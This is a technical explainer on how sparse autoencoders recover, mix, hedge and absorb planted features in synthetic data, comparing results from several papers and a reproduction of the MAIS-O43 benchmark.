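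A stronger L1 penalty helps only when the two features are positively correlated. In that case, feature 2 fires without feature 1 on 7.5 per cent of samples. A latent that contains some of feature 2 also responds to those samples, so it can fire on up to 32.5 per cent of samples instead of 25, which increases the penalty. At an L1 coefficient of 0.001, the trained latent mixed the two features, but at 0.1 it represented feature 1 alone. Chanin and colleagues note that the correlation must also be weak enough for this to work.

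In the hierarchical case, the child never fires without its parent, so a latent that mixes the two fires on exactly the same samples as a pure parent latent. The mean activation is 0.255 for the mixed latent and 0.250 for the pure one, so the penalty is nearly the same for both.

With anti-correlated features, the negative component reduces the latent's activation when both features fire and doesn't make the latent fire more often, so removing it wouldn't lower the penalty. The predicted share of −0.37 is the least certain number in the table because it depends on the latent staying slightly active when neither feature fires. If the latent has to be off on those samples, a similar calculation gives about −0.10, which is still negative.

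The mixing occurs because the autoencoder lacks a second latent. When Chanin and colleagues gave it two latents, it recovered both features perfectly in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the weak penalty of 0.001. In the hierarchical case, a second latent instead leads to absorption, where the encoder and decoder of the parent feature's latent no longer match.

They also calculated the loss directly, without training, for a tied autoencoder with one unit-length latent, moving the latent in steps from the parent's direction to the child's. When the parent fired alone on 30 per cent of samples and with the child on 10 per cent, the loss was lowest between the parent and the halfway direction. The same was true when they swapped the two percentages. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 did not move the minimum in either case. Since the correct latent has a higher loss than the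 mixed one, hedging is unlikely to be just the optimizer failing to find the right solution.

### Several children and one latent

The share of each omitted child may be small, but a parent can have many children. *Broken Latents* tests an autoencoder with one latent on four features of magnitude 1. The parent fires on 30 per cent of samples, and each of its two children fires on 40 per cent of those. The fourth feature is independent and fires on 20 per cent of samples. The latent mixed the parent with both children and excluded the independent feature entirely. Tied and untied autoencoders gave nearly the same result.

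The covariance calculation agrees with this pattern. If the children fire independently of each other when the parent is present, each has a predicted share of about 0.53. The fourth feature has zero covariance with the others, so its share is zero. The latent's cosine similarity with the parent is then 0.80, compared with 0.97 in the two-feature case.

The MAIS-O43 threshold of 0.95 would therefore count the two-feature latent as a correct recovery but reject this one.

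The mixing of parent and child features matters for Matryoshka autoencoders, which train the first few latents to reconstruct the data by themselves in the hope that they will represent parent features cleanly. *Broken Latents* adds that the problem should be milder if a parent usually fires alone and only rarely with any particular child. But many rare children can still add up. For example, twenty children with a share of 0.05 each would together contribute a component about 0.22 times as long as the parent's.

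*SynthSAEBench* has thousands of features in this position. Its 4,096 most frequent features include all the roots, children and grandchildren of its family trees, but only 1,408 of the 8,192 great-grandchildren. If a dictionary with 4,096 latents keeps the most frequent features, the other 6,784 great-grandchildren have no latent of their own, though their parents do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that squared error then rewards mixed latents, but they argue that a good design should recover features cleanly anyway. They also found that stronger correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging.

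### Five latents and an omitted parent

The mixing becomes more complicated with several latents. *Broken Latents* reuses the 20 features and five latents, but makes feature 12 fire whenever feature 5 or feature 7 does. Feature 12 is thus the parent of two features that the autoencoder keeps, but its p × m² is too low for it to get a latent.

The tied autoencoder still represented features 4, 6 and 8 correctly. The latents for features 5 and 7 each included part of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other's feature. According to the post, the negative amounts are a correction for when features 5 and 7 fire together, because both latents then add some of feature 12 and the total would otherwise be too large.

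The five latents were still perpendicular to one another, because a tied autoencoder has no other way to keep its latents from interfering. This constraint also explains the negative parts. Suppose latent 5 is proportional to d₅ + x d₁₂ − y d₇ and latent 7 to d₇ + x d₁₂ − y d₅. Their dot product is proportional to x² − 2y, so they are perpendicular only if y = x²/2. If x is 0.4, y must be 0.08, which gives each latent a coefficient of −0.08 on the other's main feature. Since the mixed latents are already perpendicular, an extra penalty on overlap between latents would not remove the mixing.

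The mixing did leave a trace in how strongly the latents fired. In a histogram of activations, each correct latent had one peak and each mixed latent had four. For example, let the latent for feature 7 be 0.91d₇ + 0.40d₁₂ − 0.09d₅, which has a length of almost one. With magnitudes of 13, 8 and 15 for features 7, 12 and 5, and no threshold, its activations are:

| Features firing | Activation |
|---|---|
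| 12 | 3.2 |
| 12 and 5 | 1.9 |
| 12 and 7 | 15.0 |
| 12, 7 and 5 | 13.7 |

The weak activations come from samples without feature 7, where the latent responds only to the part of feature 12 mixed into it. This suggested a fix that doesn't require knowing the true features. During training, the modified method tracks each latent's largest activation over the past 50 batches and sets a cut-off at 0.7 times that value. When a latent's activation is below the cut-off, an extra loss term penalises its decoder vector for not being perpendicular to the input. In the example, the cut-off would be about 10.5, so the penalty would apply to the two weak peaks but not the two strong ones. Once the latent no longer contains feature 12, it also no longer needs to contain a negative amount of feature 5.

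The extra term had a coefficient of 10,000. Training omitted it for the first 50 million samples so that the latents could settle on their main features, then phased it in over the next 50 million. After 150 million samples in total, the autoencoder again represented features 4 to 8 without any mixing.

The repair was less successful when the parent was a feature that the autoencoder would normally keep. In the next experiment, feature 6 had to fire whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. Ordinary training then used only two latents for mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7, leaving the third to represent feature 3. This favours the variance version of the selection rule, which ranks feature 3 next, whereas p × m² ranks feature 9 next.

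With the extra loss, the autoencoder learned features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 cleanly but did not represent feature 6 at all, which had the highest p × m² of all 20 features. The repaired dictionary contained only true features, but not the five most useful ones. The post suggests that the extra loss made it hard for the latent that had learned feature 3 to switch to feature 6.

Adding superposition changed the results little. The experiment placed the 20 features in 19 dimensions, where their cosine similarities were about ±0.05, close to the smallest overlap possible. Ordinary training gave a noisier version of the same mixtures, and training with the extra loss again recovered features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 but not 6.

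*Broken Latents* reports difficulty applying the method to language models. It suggests that the activation peaks may overlap too much to separate with a simple cut-off, or that each latent may take in too many features. It is also unclear whether the strongest peak of a real latent always belongs to the feature the latent should represent.

Researchers can still estimate hedging in a language model, because a latent that has absorbed part of a missing feature should lose that part when the feature gets its own latent. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, this measure fell sharply as they increased the width from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

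## As many latents as true features

With one latent available for each true feature (L = N), an autoencoder no longer has to leave any feature out. If the features are perpendicular, this is enough for perfect recovery. When there are far more features than dimensions, recovery was almost complete in one experiment and almost zero in others, so the outcome depends on more than the width.

### Perpendicular features

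Suppose four perpendicular features of magnitude 1 fire independently, each on 20 per cent of samples, and the autoencoder has four latents. Let each latent's encoder and decoder vectors equal a different feature, with b and the threshold terms at zero. The other three features contribute nothing to the dot product of dᵢ with the activation, so it equals cᵢ and the reconstruction is perfect.

With only four latents, replacing the planted latent for feature 1 with one halfway between features 1 and 2 raises the total loss at λ = 0.1. The halfway latent reproduces the pair at an L1 penalty of √2 instead of 2, but the autoencoder can no longer properly reconstruct feature 1 on the 16 per cent of samples where it appears without feature 2. The squared error on those samples is 0.5, so the average error rises by 0.08, while the average penalty falls by only about 0.07λ, or 0.007. The 15-atom dictionary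 in the earlier example had a lower L1 loss than the planted one because it had room for the single features as well as the combinations.

If each feature sometimes fires alone, no set of four atoms has a lower penalty than atoms pointing along the true features, unless it adds reconstruction error. Four atoms that span the space of the features can combine to form each activation in only one way, so when two features fire together, the penalty is the sum of their separate penalties. The penalty for a single feature is lowest when an atom points exactly along it.

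Trained autoencoders reach this solution. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a BatchTopK autoencoder that perfectly learned five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with the number of active latents set to the true average of two. Another learned 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions exactly, with an average of 11 active. Many of the features in both datasets were correlated, so correlation alone doesn't prevent recovery when every feature can have its own latent.

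### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are much more crowded, with 32 features per dimension. The features fire independently, and most of their magnitudes lie between 0.6 and 1.6. In the constant setting, every feature fires with probability 0.00625, so 20 of the 3,200 are active on average. In the variable setting, the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.000003 to 0.06, and again about 20 features are active on average.

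The study trained four designs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones: TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. In the constant setting, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

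In the variable setting, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. These percentages would be higher if features were weighted by how often they fire, because the most frequent 8 per cent account for about 55 per cent of all firings and the most frequent 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. If TopK recovered exactly the most frequent features, the features it missed would together fire only about once every three or four samples.

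An explained variance of 67 per cent is also a weak result with so many directions in so few dimensions. By a rough estimate, the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given vector, so it captures about 12 per cent of the vector's squared length. A slower algorithm that chose 20 of these random directions one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, could explain about 90 per cent of the variance.

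TopK's success is surprising because its sparsity rule fits these data less well than BatchTopK's. TopK always uses 20 latents, but the number of active features has a standard deviation of about 4.5 across samples and equals 20 on only about 9 per cent of them. The paper attributes TopK's success to this fixed number, which limits the alternative solutions that training can find. It also suggests that the success is an artifact of the simplified data, because TopK had no similar advantage over partly random autoencoders on language-model activations.

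TopK's latents may still fire on the wrong samples, which the recovery score doesn't measure. Suppose the encoder vectors equal the planted features. An active feature then produces a dot product of about 1 with its own encoder vector, but overlap with the 20 active features gives each absent feature a random dot product with a standard deviation of about 0.48. With almost 3,200 absent features, about 50 will exceed 1 by chance. Only about seven of the 20 largest dot products would belong to active features. An autoencoder could therefore learn nearly all the planted features and still misidentify which ones are active in most samples.

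### 256 features in 64 dimensions

The MAIS-O43 data are less crowded. The generator draws 256 random unit vectors in 64 dimensions and groups them into 128 ordered pairs. A setting γ, between 0 and 1, determines the share of pairs that are nested, with the first feature as parent and the second as child. Parents and features outside nested pairs fire with probability 1/32. A child fires only if it and its parent both pass independent 1-in-32 draws, so it appears in one sample in 1,024 on average. Each active feature has a magnitude drawn uniformly between 1 and 2.

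The autoencoder is the basic ReLU design with an L1 penalty, decoder vectors of length one and no learned constant b. Its loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activations. The encoder vectors start equal to the decoder vectors and then train freely for 200,000 updates, each computed from all 262,144 training samples. The full protocol has 165 combinations of γ, λ and width, with 20 random starts for each. Plascencia followed it exactly for ten combinations, nine with 256 latents and one with 512, which gave 200 trained autoencoders.

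None recovered the whole dictionary, and none contained a merge. The table shows averages for eight of the ten combinations. The last two columns show the numbers of active latents and features per sample, calculated from the published densities.

| γ | λ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features with an atom at 0.90 or above | Matched-feature fraction | Active latents | Active true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
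| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.580 | 0 | 0 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 0.001 | 75 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 0.001 | 78 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 0.005 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0 | 0 | 122 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.473 | 0.2 | 0 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 0.036 | 120 | 6.1 |

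Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, with an error of about a thousandth of the average squared length or less, but they used far too many latents. The share of latents active on a sample was 10 to 28 times the share of true features active, although this counts any activation above 10⁻⁸. By contrast, the autoencoders that failed in *Sanity Checks* had the right number of active latents but reconstructed the data only moderately well.

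The learned atoms are closer to the true features than chance (about 0.35), and a few are very close. Of the 200 autoencoders, 44 matched at least one true feature. There were 215 matches in all, most of them from the 20 autoencoders with 512 latents. These counts contradict the paper's conclusion that every atom is far from every true feature.

Doubling the width from 256 to 512 at γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.001 raised the matched-feature fraction from 0.001 to 0.036, or from less than one feature per autoencoder to about nine. It also produced the only splits, in 5 of 20 runs. No other change affected the number of matches as much, though changing λ had a larger effect on the median cosine. The number of active latents rose from 78 to 120, so the wider autoencoders were not sparser in absolute terms.

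Plascencia tested two simple explanations at γ = 0.5, λ = 0.003 and 256 latents. The first was that training had stopped too early. Doubling the number of updates to 400,000 raised the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, and the number of features with an atom at 0.90 or above stayed at about 23.

The second possible explanation was the optimiser, which used the whole dataset at each step, whereas autoencoders normally train on small random batches. With batches of 4,096 samples, the median best cosine rose to 0.739 within about 60,000 steps and then stayed there. Training all 20 autoencoders this way took under ten minutes, compared with about ten hours for the original method.

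This speed made it possible to run all 165 combinations with small batches, which added 3,300 autoencoders. Again there were no full recoveries or merges. A third of these autoencoders had only 128 latents, so only the other 2,200 tested recovery. The highest average matched-feature fraction for any combination was 0.046, with 512 latents.

Nesting had little effect. At λ = 0.01, the median best cosine stayed about the same as γ rose from 0 to 0.5 and fell somewhat at higher values. However, increasing γ also makes the children 32 times rarer, so each appears in about 256 training samples instead of about 8,200. Plascencia acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of dependence from that of rarity and proposes a control with matched frequencies.

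All 3,500 autoencoders used the same draw of the 256 directions and one basic design, without any method for reviving dead latents. The 20 runs for each combination used the same data but different starting weights. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the starting weights, but it might differ with another draw of directions or a TopK autoencoder.

### How crowded the data are

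Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough way to compare these settings. If k of N features are active in n dimensions, recovery is possible when n is larger than some constant times k ln(N/k). The required n therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) used an easier third setting in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with 1,000 features, each active on about 1 per cent of samples, in 768 dimensions.

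| Data | N | n | k | k ln(N/k) | Divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 46 | 0.06 |
| MAIS-O43, all pairs nested | 256 | 64 | 4.1 | 17 | 0.27 |
| MAIS-O43, no pairs nested | 256 | 64 | 8 | 28 | 0.43 |
| *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 101 | 1.01 |

By this measure, the *Sanity Checks* data are more than twice as hard as the hardest MAIS-O43 data. Because the constant is unknown, a ratio of 1 isn't a precise boundary. If the constant were 2, MAIS-O43 would need about 55 of its 64 dimensions, while *Sanity Checks* would need about 203 but has only 100.

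The results did not follow this ranking. TopK found almost all the atoms in the hardest setting, while the L1 autoencoder failed in a much easier one. In MAIS-O43, nesting more pairs lowered the requirement from 28 to 17 but did not improve recovery.

One reason is that the formula only describes when a slow search can work out which features are active in a single sample, given a known dictionary. Learning the dictionary is a separate problem, because training can average over many samples that contain the same feature. The formula also doesn't cover encoders that have to find the active features in one step, or whether training will reach the right dictionary. Recovery can therefore fail even when the ratio is low, and training may still learn the atoms when the ratio is near 1.

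The training method matters even when the autoencoder has plenty of latents. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders each recovered about 84 or 85 per cent of the features at a threshold of 0.95, while the L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none. The autoencoders had 16,000 latents, so the experiment doesn't test matched width, and the scores use encoder vectors, which may not point in the same directions as the features. But it does show that BatchTopK can learn a large dictionary under easier conditions.

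### A wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder with the right width can still fail to recover perpendicular features if too few latents are allowed to fire. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this on its five-feature data by lowering the average number of active latents from 2 to 1.8. The autoencoder started with the correct features, so any change came from training. When feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four, training added some of feature 0 to each of their latents. When the correlation was negative, training subtracted some instead. Without correlation, the features did not mix.

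A two-feature example from the paper's proof shows why this happens. Suppose feature 1 fires alone on 40 per cent of samples, both features fire on another 40 per cent, and only one latent can be active. A latent that represents feature 1 correctly leaves an error of 1 whenever both fire, for an average of 0.4. A latent halfway between the two features has an error of 0.5 when feature 1 fires alone and none when both fire, for an average of 0.2, so training moves away from the correct latent.

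The proof implies that the autoencoder mixes any two features that ever fire together, even if they are independent. This seems to conflict with the experiment with uncorrelated features. A likely reason is that the autoencoder in the proof has no learned constant. In the single-latent case, a constant removed the benefit of mixing independent features, and it may do the same here.

Setting the limit too low did more damage than setting it too high. In the 50-feature data, where the correct limit was 11, a limit of 5 corrupted every latent, while a limit of 18 left many of them correct. With a limit of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the planted dictionary had 4.88, so an experimenter comparing them by reconstruction error would reject the planted dictionary, which is the correct one.

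The paper proposes using the overlap between atoms to look for the right number of latents when the true features are unknown. Atoms that mix features tend to share components, so they overlap more with one another. The average absolute cosine similarity between atoms was lowest at the true number in the 50-feature data, and roughly so when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions.

A wrong target can't explain the failures in *Sanity Checks*, where the features were independent and the target equalled the true average. That explanation may fit MAIS-O43 better, because its autoencoders used at least 75 latents for samples with four to eight active features. However, that number resulted from the L1 penalty and the encoder and wasn't set directly.

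### The limits of a one-step encoder

O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder with a single linear map can't recover every sparse combination of features. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. Their argument starts with samples in which only one feature fires. Before the ReLU, latent i must respond to feature i with the correct magnitude and to every other feature with zero or a negative number. When features i and j fire together, latent i's response is the sum of its responses to the two features, because the map is linear. This sum is correct only if latent i's response to feature j is exactly zero.

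The same must hold for every pair, so each latent must be unaffected by every feature but its own. That requires N independent directions, but the activation has only n dimensions, fewer than N.

This is a worst-case result about exact recovery of activations. It doesn't rule out an encoder that is right on most samples, and it doesn't apply directly to the atoms. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 16 latents, the autoencoder did moderately worse than sparse coding, which searches for the best activations separately for each sample. The correlation between recovered and true activations was more than 10 per cent higher for sparse coding, and its dictionary scored about 10 per cent higher. Part of this advantage may come from the data, because half of the planted magnitudes were negative and a ReLU latent can't take negative values.

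### A weak penalty

The one-step encoder could have a much larger effect when the penalty is weak, as it was in MAIS-O43. Plascencia suggests that shrinkage from the L1 penalty could explain why alignment worsened between λ = 0.003 and λ = 0.01, though the measurements don't isolate the cause. With this loss, the penalty lowers the activation of a latent for a single feature by only λ, so even the largest λ would shrink magnitudes of 1 to 2 by at most 1 per cent, which seems too little to hide the features.

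A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the penalty was too small to favour the planted dictionary. At γ = 0.5, about six features fire with an average magnitude of 1.5, so the correct activations sum to about 9. The dictionary described earlier, which has two latents for each coordinate axis and no reconstruction error, would have activations that sum to about 24. At λ = 0.01, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.24, so the planted dictionary has the lower loss only if its reconstruction term is below 0.15.

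A one-step encoder would probably exceed that limit. If the encoder vectors equal the planted features, overlap with the other five active features adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.43 to each activation. This adds about 0.55 to the loss, not counting latents that fire by mistake. Better encoder vectors could remove only about a quarter of the noise variance, because there are four times as many features as dimensions. At lower values of λ, the planted dictionary has even less room for error.

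If this estimate is right, the dense solutions have a lower training loss than the planted dictionary for every λ in the experiment. So training missed the true features because they were not at the minimum of the loss, rather than because it failed to find the minimum. The planted dictionary might have the lower loss with λ several times larger than 0.01, but this is uncertain because alignment was already falling at the top of the tested range.

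Plascencia leaves open why the merges are missing. In Levine's two-feature result, the best dictionary merges parent and child, but this assumes the best possible activations for each sample. The missing merges could be due to the one-step encoder, the larger number of features, the limited data or the course of training, and the estimate points to the encoder.

### Spurious minima

Training can also stop at a poor solution when a better one exists. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two perpendicular features and two latents, at most one of which can be active at a time. Latent 1 responds equally to both features and has the decoder vector (½, ½), while latent 2 is dead. Whichever feature fires, the reconstruction is (½, ½), with a squared error of ½.

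This solution is worse than giving each feature its own latent, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't improve it as long as latent 1 still responds to both features. Latent 2 receives no signal that would bring it into use. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum. They proved that, when there are at least as many latents as features, a partial minimum exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among the latents that assigns two or more features to some latent.

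The theorem doesn't directly apply to the two larger experiments. It uses an approximation in which features fire one at a time, and its error bound requires each feature to fire with a probability of at most 1/N. In the constant setting of *Sanity Checks*, features fire at 20 times that limit, and most features in MAIS-O43 fire at eight times the limit. A partial minimum also doesn't necessarily trap an optimiser that changes the encoder and decoder together.

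The MAIS-O43 results give little sign that runs got stuck in poor solutions by chance. Within each combination of settings, the final losses from the 20 random starts agreed to three decimal places. Runs stuck in different poor solutions would probably have varied more.

*Sparse but Wrong* provides more direct evidence that training can get stuck at matched width. It trained autoencoders on the 50-feature data, gradually changing the number of active latents to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and then holding it there for 5,000 more. Autoencoders that started with 20 active latents learned the correct features, but those that started with 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

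A similar trap could explain why BatchTopK failed in *Sanity Checks* while TopK succeeded on the same data. One could test this by starting BatchTopK from the planted features. If it kept them and reached a lower loss than the ordinary runs, that would show that the ordinary runs had failed to find a better solution. If training moved away from them, that would suggest that the loss favours other atoms.

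## Absorption of parent features into child latents

An autoencoder with one latent per feature can recover perpendicular features when each sometimes fires alone. A child feature fires only when its parent does, so a dictionary with an incorrect feature direction can have a lower loss than the dictionary used to generate the data, even when the number of latents equals the number of features.

### The saving from a joint atom

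Suppose there is a parent feature d₁ and a child feature d₂, perpendicular to each other and both of magnitude 1. The activation is d₁ when the parent fires alone and d₁ + d₂ when both fire. The planted dictionary, with atoms d₁ and d₂, reconstructs both cases perfectly. So does a dictionary that keeps d₁ but replaces d₂ with the joint atom (d₁ + d₂)/√2. The two dictionaries differ only in their activations:

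| Features firing | Planted: parent's latent | Planted: child's latent | Planted: sum | Joint: parent's latent | Joint: child's latent | Joint: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Each time the parent and child features fire together, the joint atom lowers the L1 penalty by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ. When the parent fires alone, the penalty is unchanged. The parent's latent still has the right atom, but it no longer fires when the child is present.

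A parent and child feature produce only two different activations, the parent alone and the parent with the child. At matched width, absorption can occur because two latents are enough to give each combination its own atom. Two independent features don't have this problem because they produce three different activations (d₁, d₂ and d₁ + d₂), and two atoms can't align with all three.

A joint atom still lowers the penalty when the features differ in strength or aren't exactly perpendicular. A parent of magnitude 3 and a child of magnitude 4 have a penalty of 7λ with separate atoms and 5λ with a joint one. For two features of magnitude 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.15, the reduction is still 0.48λ, compared with 0.59λ if they were perpendicular. The reduction is larger in deeper hierarchies. A great-grandchild fires together with three ancestors, so four perpendicular features of magnitude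 1 have a penalty of 4λ with separate atoms and 2λ with one joint atom.

### How the parent's latent switches off

The encoder has to silence the parent's latent when the child fires. With b and the threshold terms at zero, these vectors do it:

- Parent's latent: encoder d₁ − d₂, decoder d₁.
- Child's latent: encoder √2 d₂, decoder (d₁ + d₂)/√2.

When the parent feature fires alone, its latent has activation 1 and the child's latent has activation 0. When both features fire, the parent's latent has activation 1 − 1 = 0 and the child's latent has activation √2. The parent latent's encoder vector therefore includes the child feature with a minus sign, while its decoder vector doesn't include the child feature at all.

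Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that a gradual version of this change lowers the loss at every step. They gave the parent's latent the encoder vector d₁ − δd₂ and the child's latent the decoder vector d₂ + δd₁, then raised δ from 0 to 1. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the summed activations for a joint firing fall from 2 to 2 − δ. Full absorption saves λ in their calculation, rather than 0.59λ, because they let the child's decoder vector grow longer than one. With decoder vectors of length one, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The sum still falls steadily, so gradient training can move from the planted dictionary to the absorbing one without passing through a worse solution.

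### Four features and four latents

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder that had four latents, using data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each of magnitude 1. Feature 0 fired on 25 per cent of samples, and features 1, 2 and 3 each fired on 5 per cent. They trained the autoencoder on 100 million activations with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003.

In the control, all four features fired independently, and the autoencoder learned each one perfectly in both its encoder and its decoder. In the test condition, feature 1 fired only when feature 0 did, but its overall rate was still 5 per cent. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder vector, but its encoder now contained a negative amount of feature 1. The latent for feature 1 detected feature 1 in its encoder but combined features 0 and 1 in its decoder. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct.

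When both features fired in a companion run on the same kind of data, the child's latent activated at 1.42, close to the predicted √2, and the parent's latent did not activate.

The parent feature, feature 0, is active in 25 per cent of samples, but its latent doesn't fire in the 5 per cent where the child is also active, so the latent's recall is 0.8. Its precision is still perfect, so someone who looked only at samples where it fires would see feature 0 every time and have no reason to suspect that it misses any.

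The penalty in this experiment was tiny, and absorption lowered it by only about 0.59 × 0.00003 × 0.05 per sample, less than a millionth. This reduction still decided the outcome because both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so absorption adds no reconstruction error to offset it.

### The two-feature optimum

The absorbing dictionary is also the optimum in the MAIS agenda's two-feature theorem, as Plascencia states it. The theorem assumes exact coding, where a separate search, not an encoder, finds the best activations for each sample. Absorption is therefore not a side effect of a limited encoder. The theorem's source is less settled than a journal article. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the MAIS repository as a living compilation that includes pre-publication manuscripts.

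The same result holds for features of fixed magnitude. Atoms have length one and activations can't be negative, so the activations on any sample must sum to at least the length of the reconstruction, just as a path made of several straight pieces can't be shorter than the direct line. A single atom pointing straight at the sample therefore reconstructs it with the smallest possible sum. The absorbing dictionary has such an atom for each of the two activations that occur, so no other dictionary has a lower loss.

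This holds at any dictionary width. Adding a third latent to this pair would not recover the planted child atom, because the loss is already at its minimum.

Tang and colleagues describe another way to reach a similar firing pattern. They start with a latent that responds to several related features and shrink its encoder vector until the feature with the weakest response falls below the firing threshold. A new latent then represents that feature instead. The construction proves that an encoder can produce the pattern. It doesn't rely on the reduction in the L1 penalty when features fire together, since their approximation treats features as firing one at a time.

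### When the parent's strength varies

A joint atom contains parent and child in a fixed ratio. If the parent's magnitude varies while the child's stays the same, no single atom fits every sample. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's magnitude vary around 1 and obtained what they call partial absorption:

| Parent's magnitude | Child's magnitude | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
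| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child's atom that contains 0.78 units of the parent for every unit of the child. Such an atom needs an activation of √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27 to supply one unit of the child, and this also supplies 0.78 units of the parent. The parent's latent then adds the missing 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 in the second row and 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 in the third. In the last row, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much of the parent, and the parent's latent can't subtract the excess because its activation can't be negative.

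The autoencoder can correct exactly for too little of the parent in the child's atom but not for too much, so with a weak penalty the atom should contain only about as much of the parent as is present in nearly every joint firing. Partial absorption still incurs a smaller penalty than no absorption, since the activations for a joint firing at full strength sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for the planted dictionary (no absorption) and 1.41 for full absorption.

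It is also easier to overlook. If an experimenter counts any positive activation as a firing, the parent's latent has recall close to 1, even though its activation drops by almost four fifths whenever the child appears.

### When the child sometimes fires alone

If the child can also fire without its parent, the joint atom adds reconstruction error. The best reconstruction of d₂ alone from (d₁ + d₂)/√2 uses an activation of about 0.71 and leaves a squared error of 0.5. Whether absorption lowers the loss then depends on how often the child fires alone and on the size of the penalty.

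A small calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let the child's atom contain s units of the parent for every unit of the child. For small s, each joint firing saves about λs in penalty, and each lone firing of the child adds an error of about s². If the features fire together with probability q and the child fires alone with probability r, the loss is lowest at

s ≈ λq / 2r.

A little absorption lowers the loss for any positive λ and q, because the saving grows with s and the error with s². The amount is usually far too small to notice. In the independent control above, q is 0.0125 and r is 0.0375, so s is about 0.000005. In the hedging experiments, s was about 0.0003 for the positively correlated pair that two latents recovered.

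The companion experiments tested a child that fired with its parent 95 per cent of the time and alone 5 per cent of the time, using two L1 coefficients:

| L1 coefficient | Features firing | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Parent alone | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.005 | Both | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| 0.005 | Child alone | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | Parent alone | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.02 | Both | 0 | 1.40 |
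| 0.02 | Child alone | 0 | 0.70 |

With the weaker penalty, both latents fired when both features were present, and the child's atom contained about 0.4 units of the parent. With the stronger penalty, absorption was complete. The child's latent activated at about 0.7, as expected, when the child feature fired alone, so the autoencoder reconstructed those samples badly.

The formula explains why a stronger penalty increased absorption, but it predicts much less absorption than occurred, with s at about 0.05 for the weaker penalty and 0.19 for the stronger one. The reason for this gap is unclear.

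The experimenters also could not explain why, at the stronger penalty, the encoder of the child's latent contained some of the parent. The activations suggest this is because the latent has to produce 1.41 when both features fire but only 0.71 when the child fires alone. Its encoder must therefore add about 0.71 for the parent and use a negative threshold term to keep the latent off when the parent fires alone.

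### Several children of one parent

When a parent feature has several children, each child's latent can absorb some of the parent's firings. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues used a parent that fired on 25 per cent of samples and three children that each fired on 15 per cent of the samples where the parent fired. In an ordinary autoencoder, the encoder of the parent's latent had a negative component for each of the three children.

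How much of the parent each child latent can absorb depends on whether siblings fire together. If they never do, as in *SynthSAEBench*, each child's atom can contain the whole parent without causing any error. If siblings are independent, two of them sometimes fire at once. If both their atoms contained the whole parent, the reconstruction would then include it twice, and the parent's latent could not subtract the extra copy.

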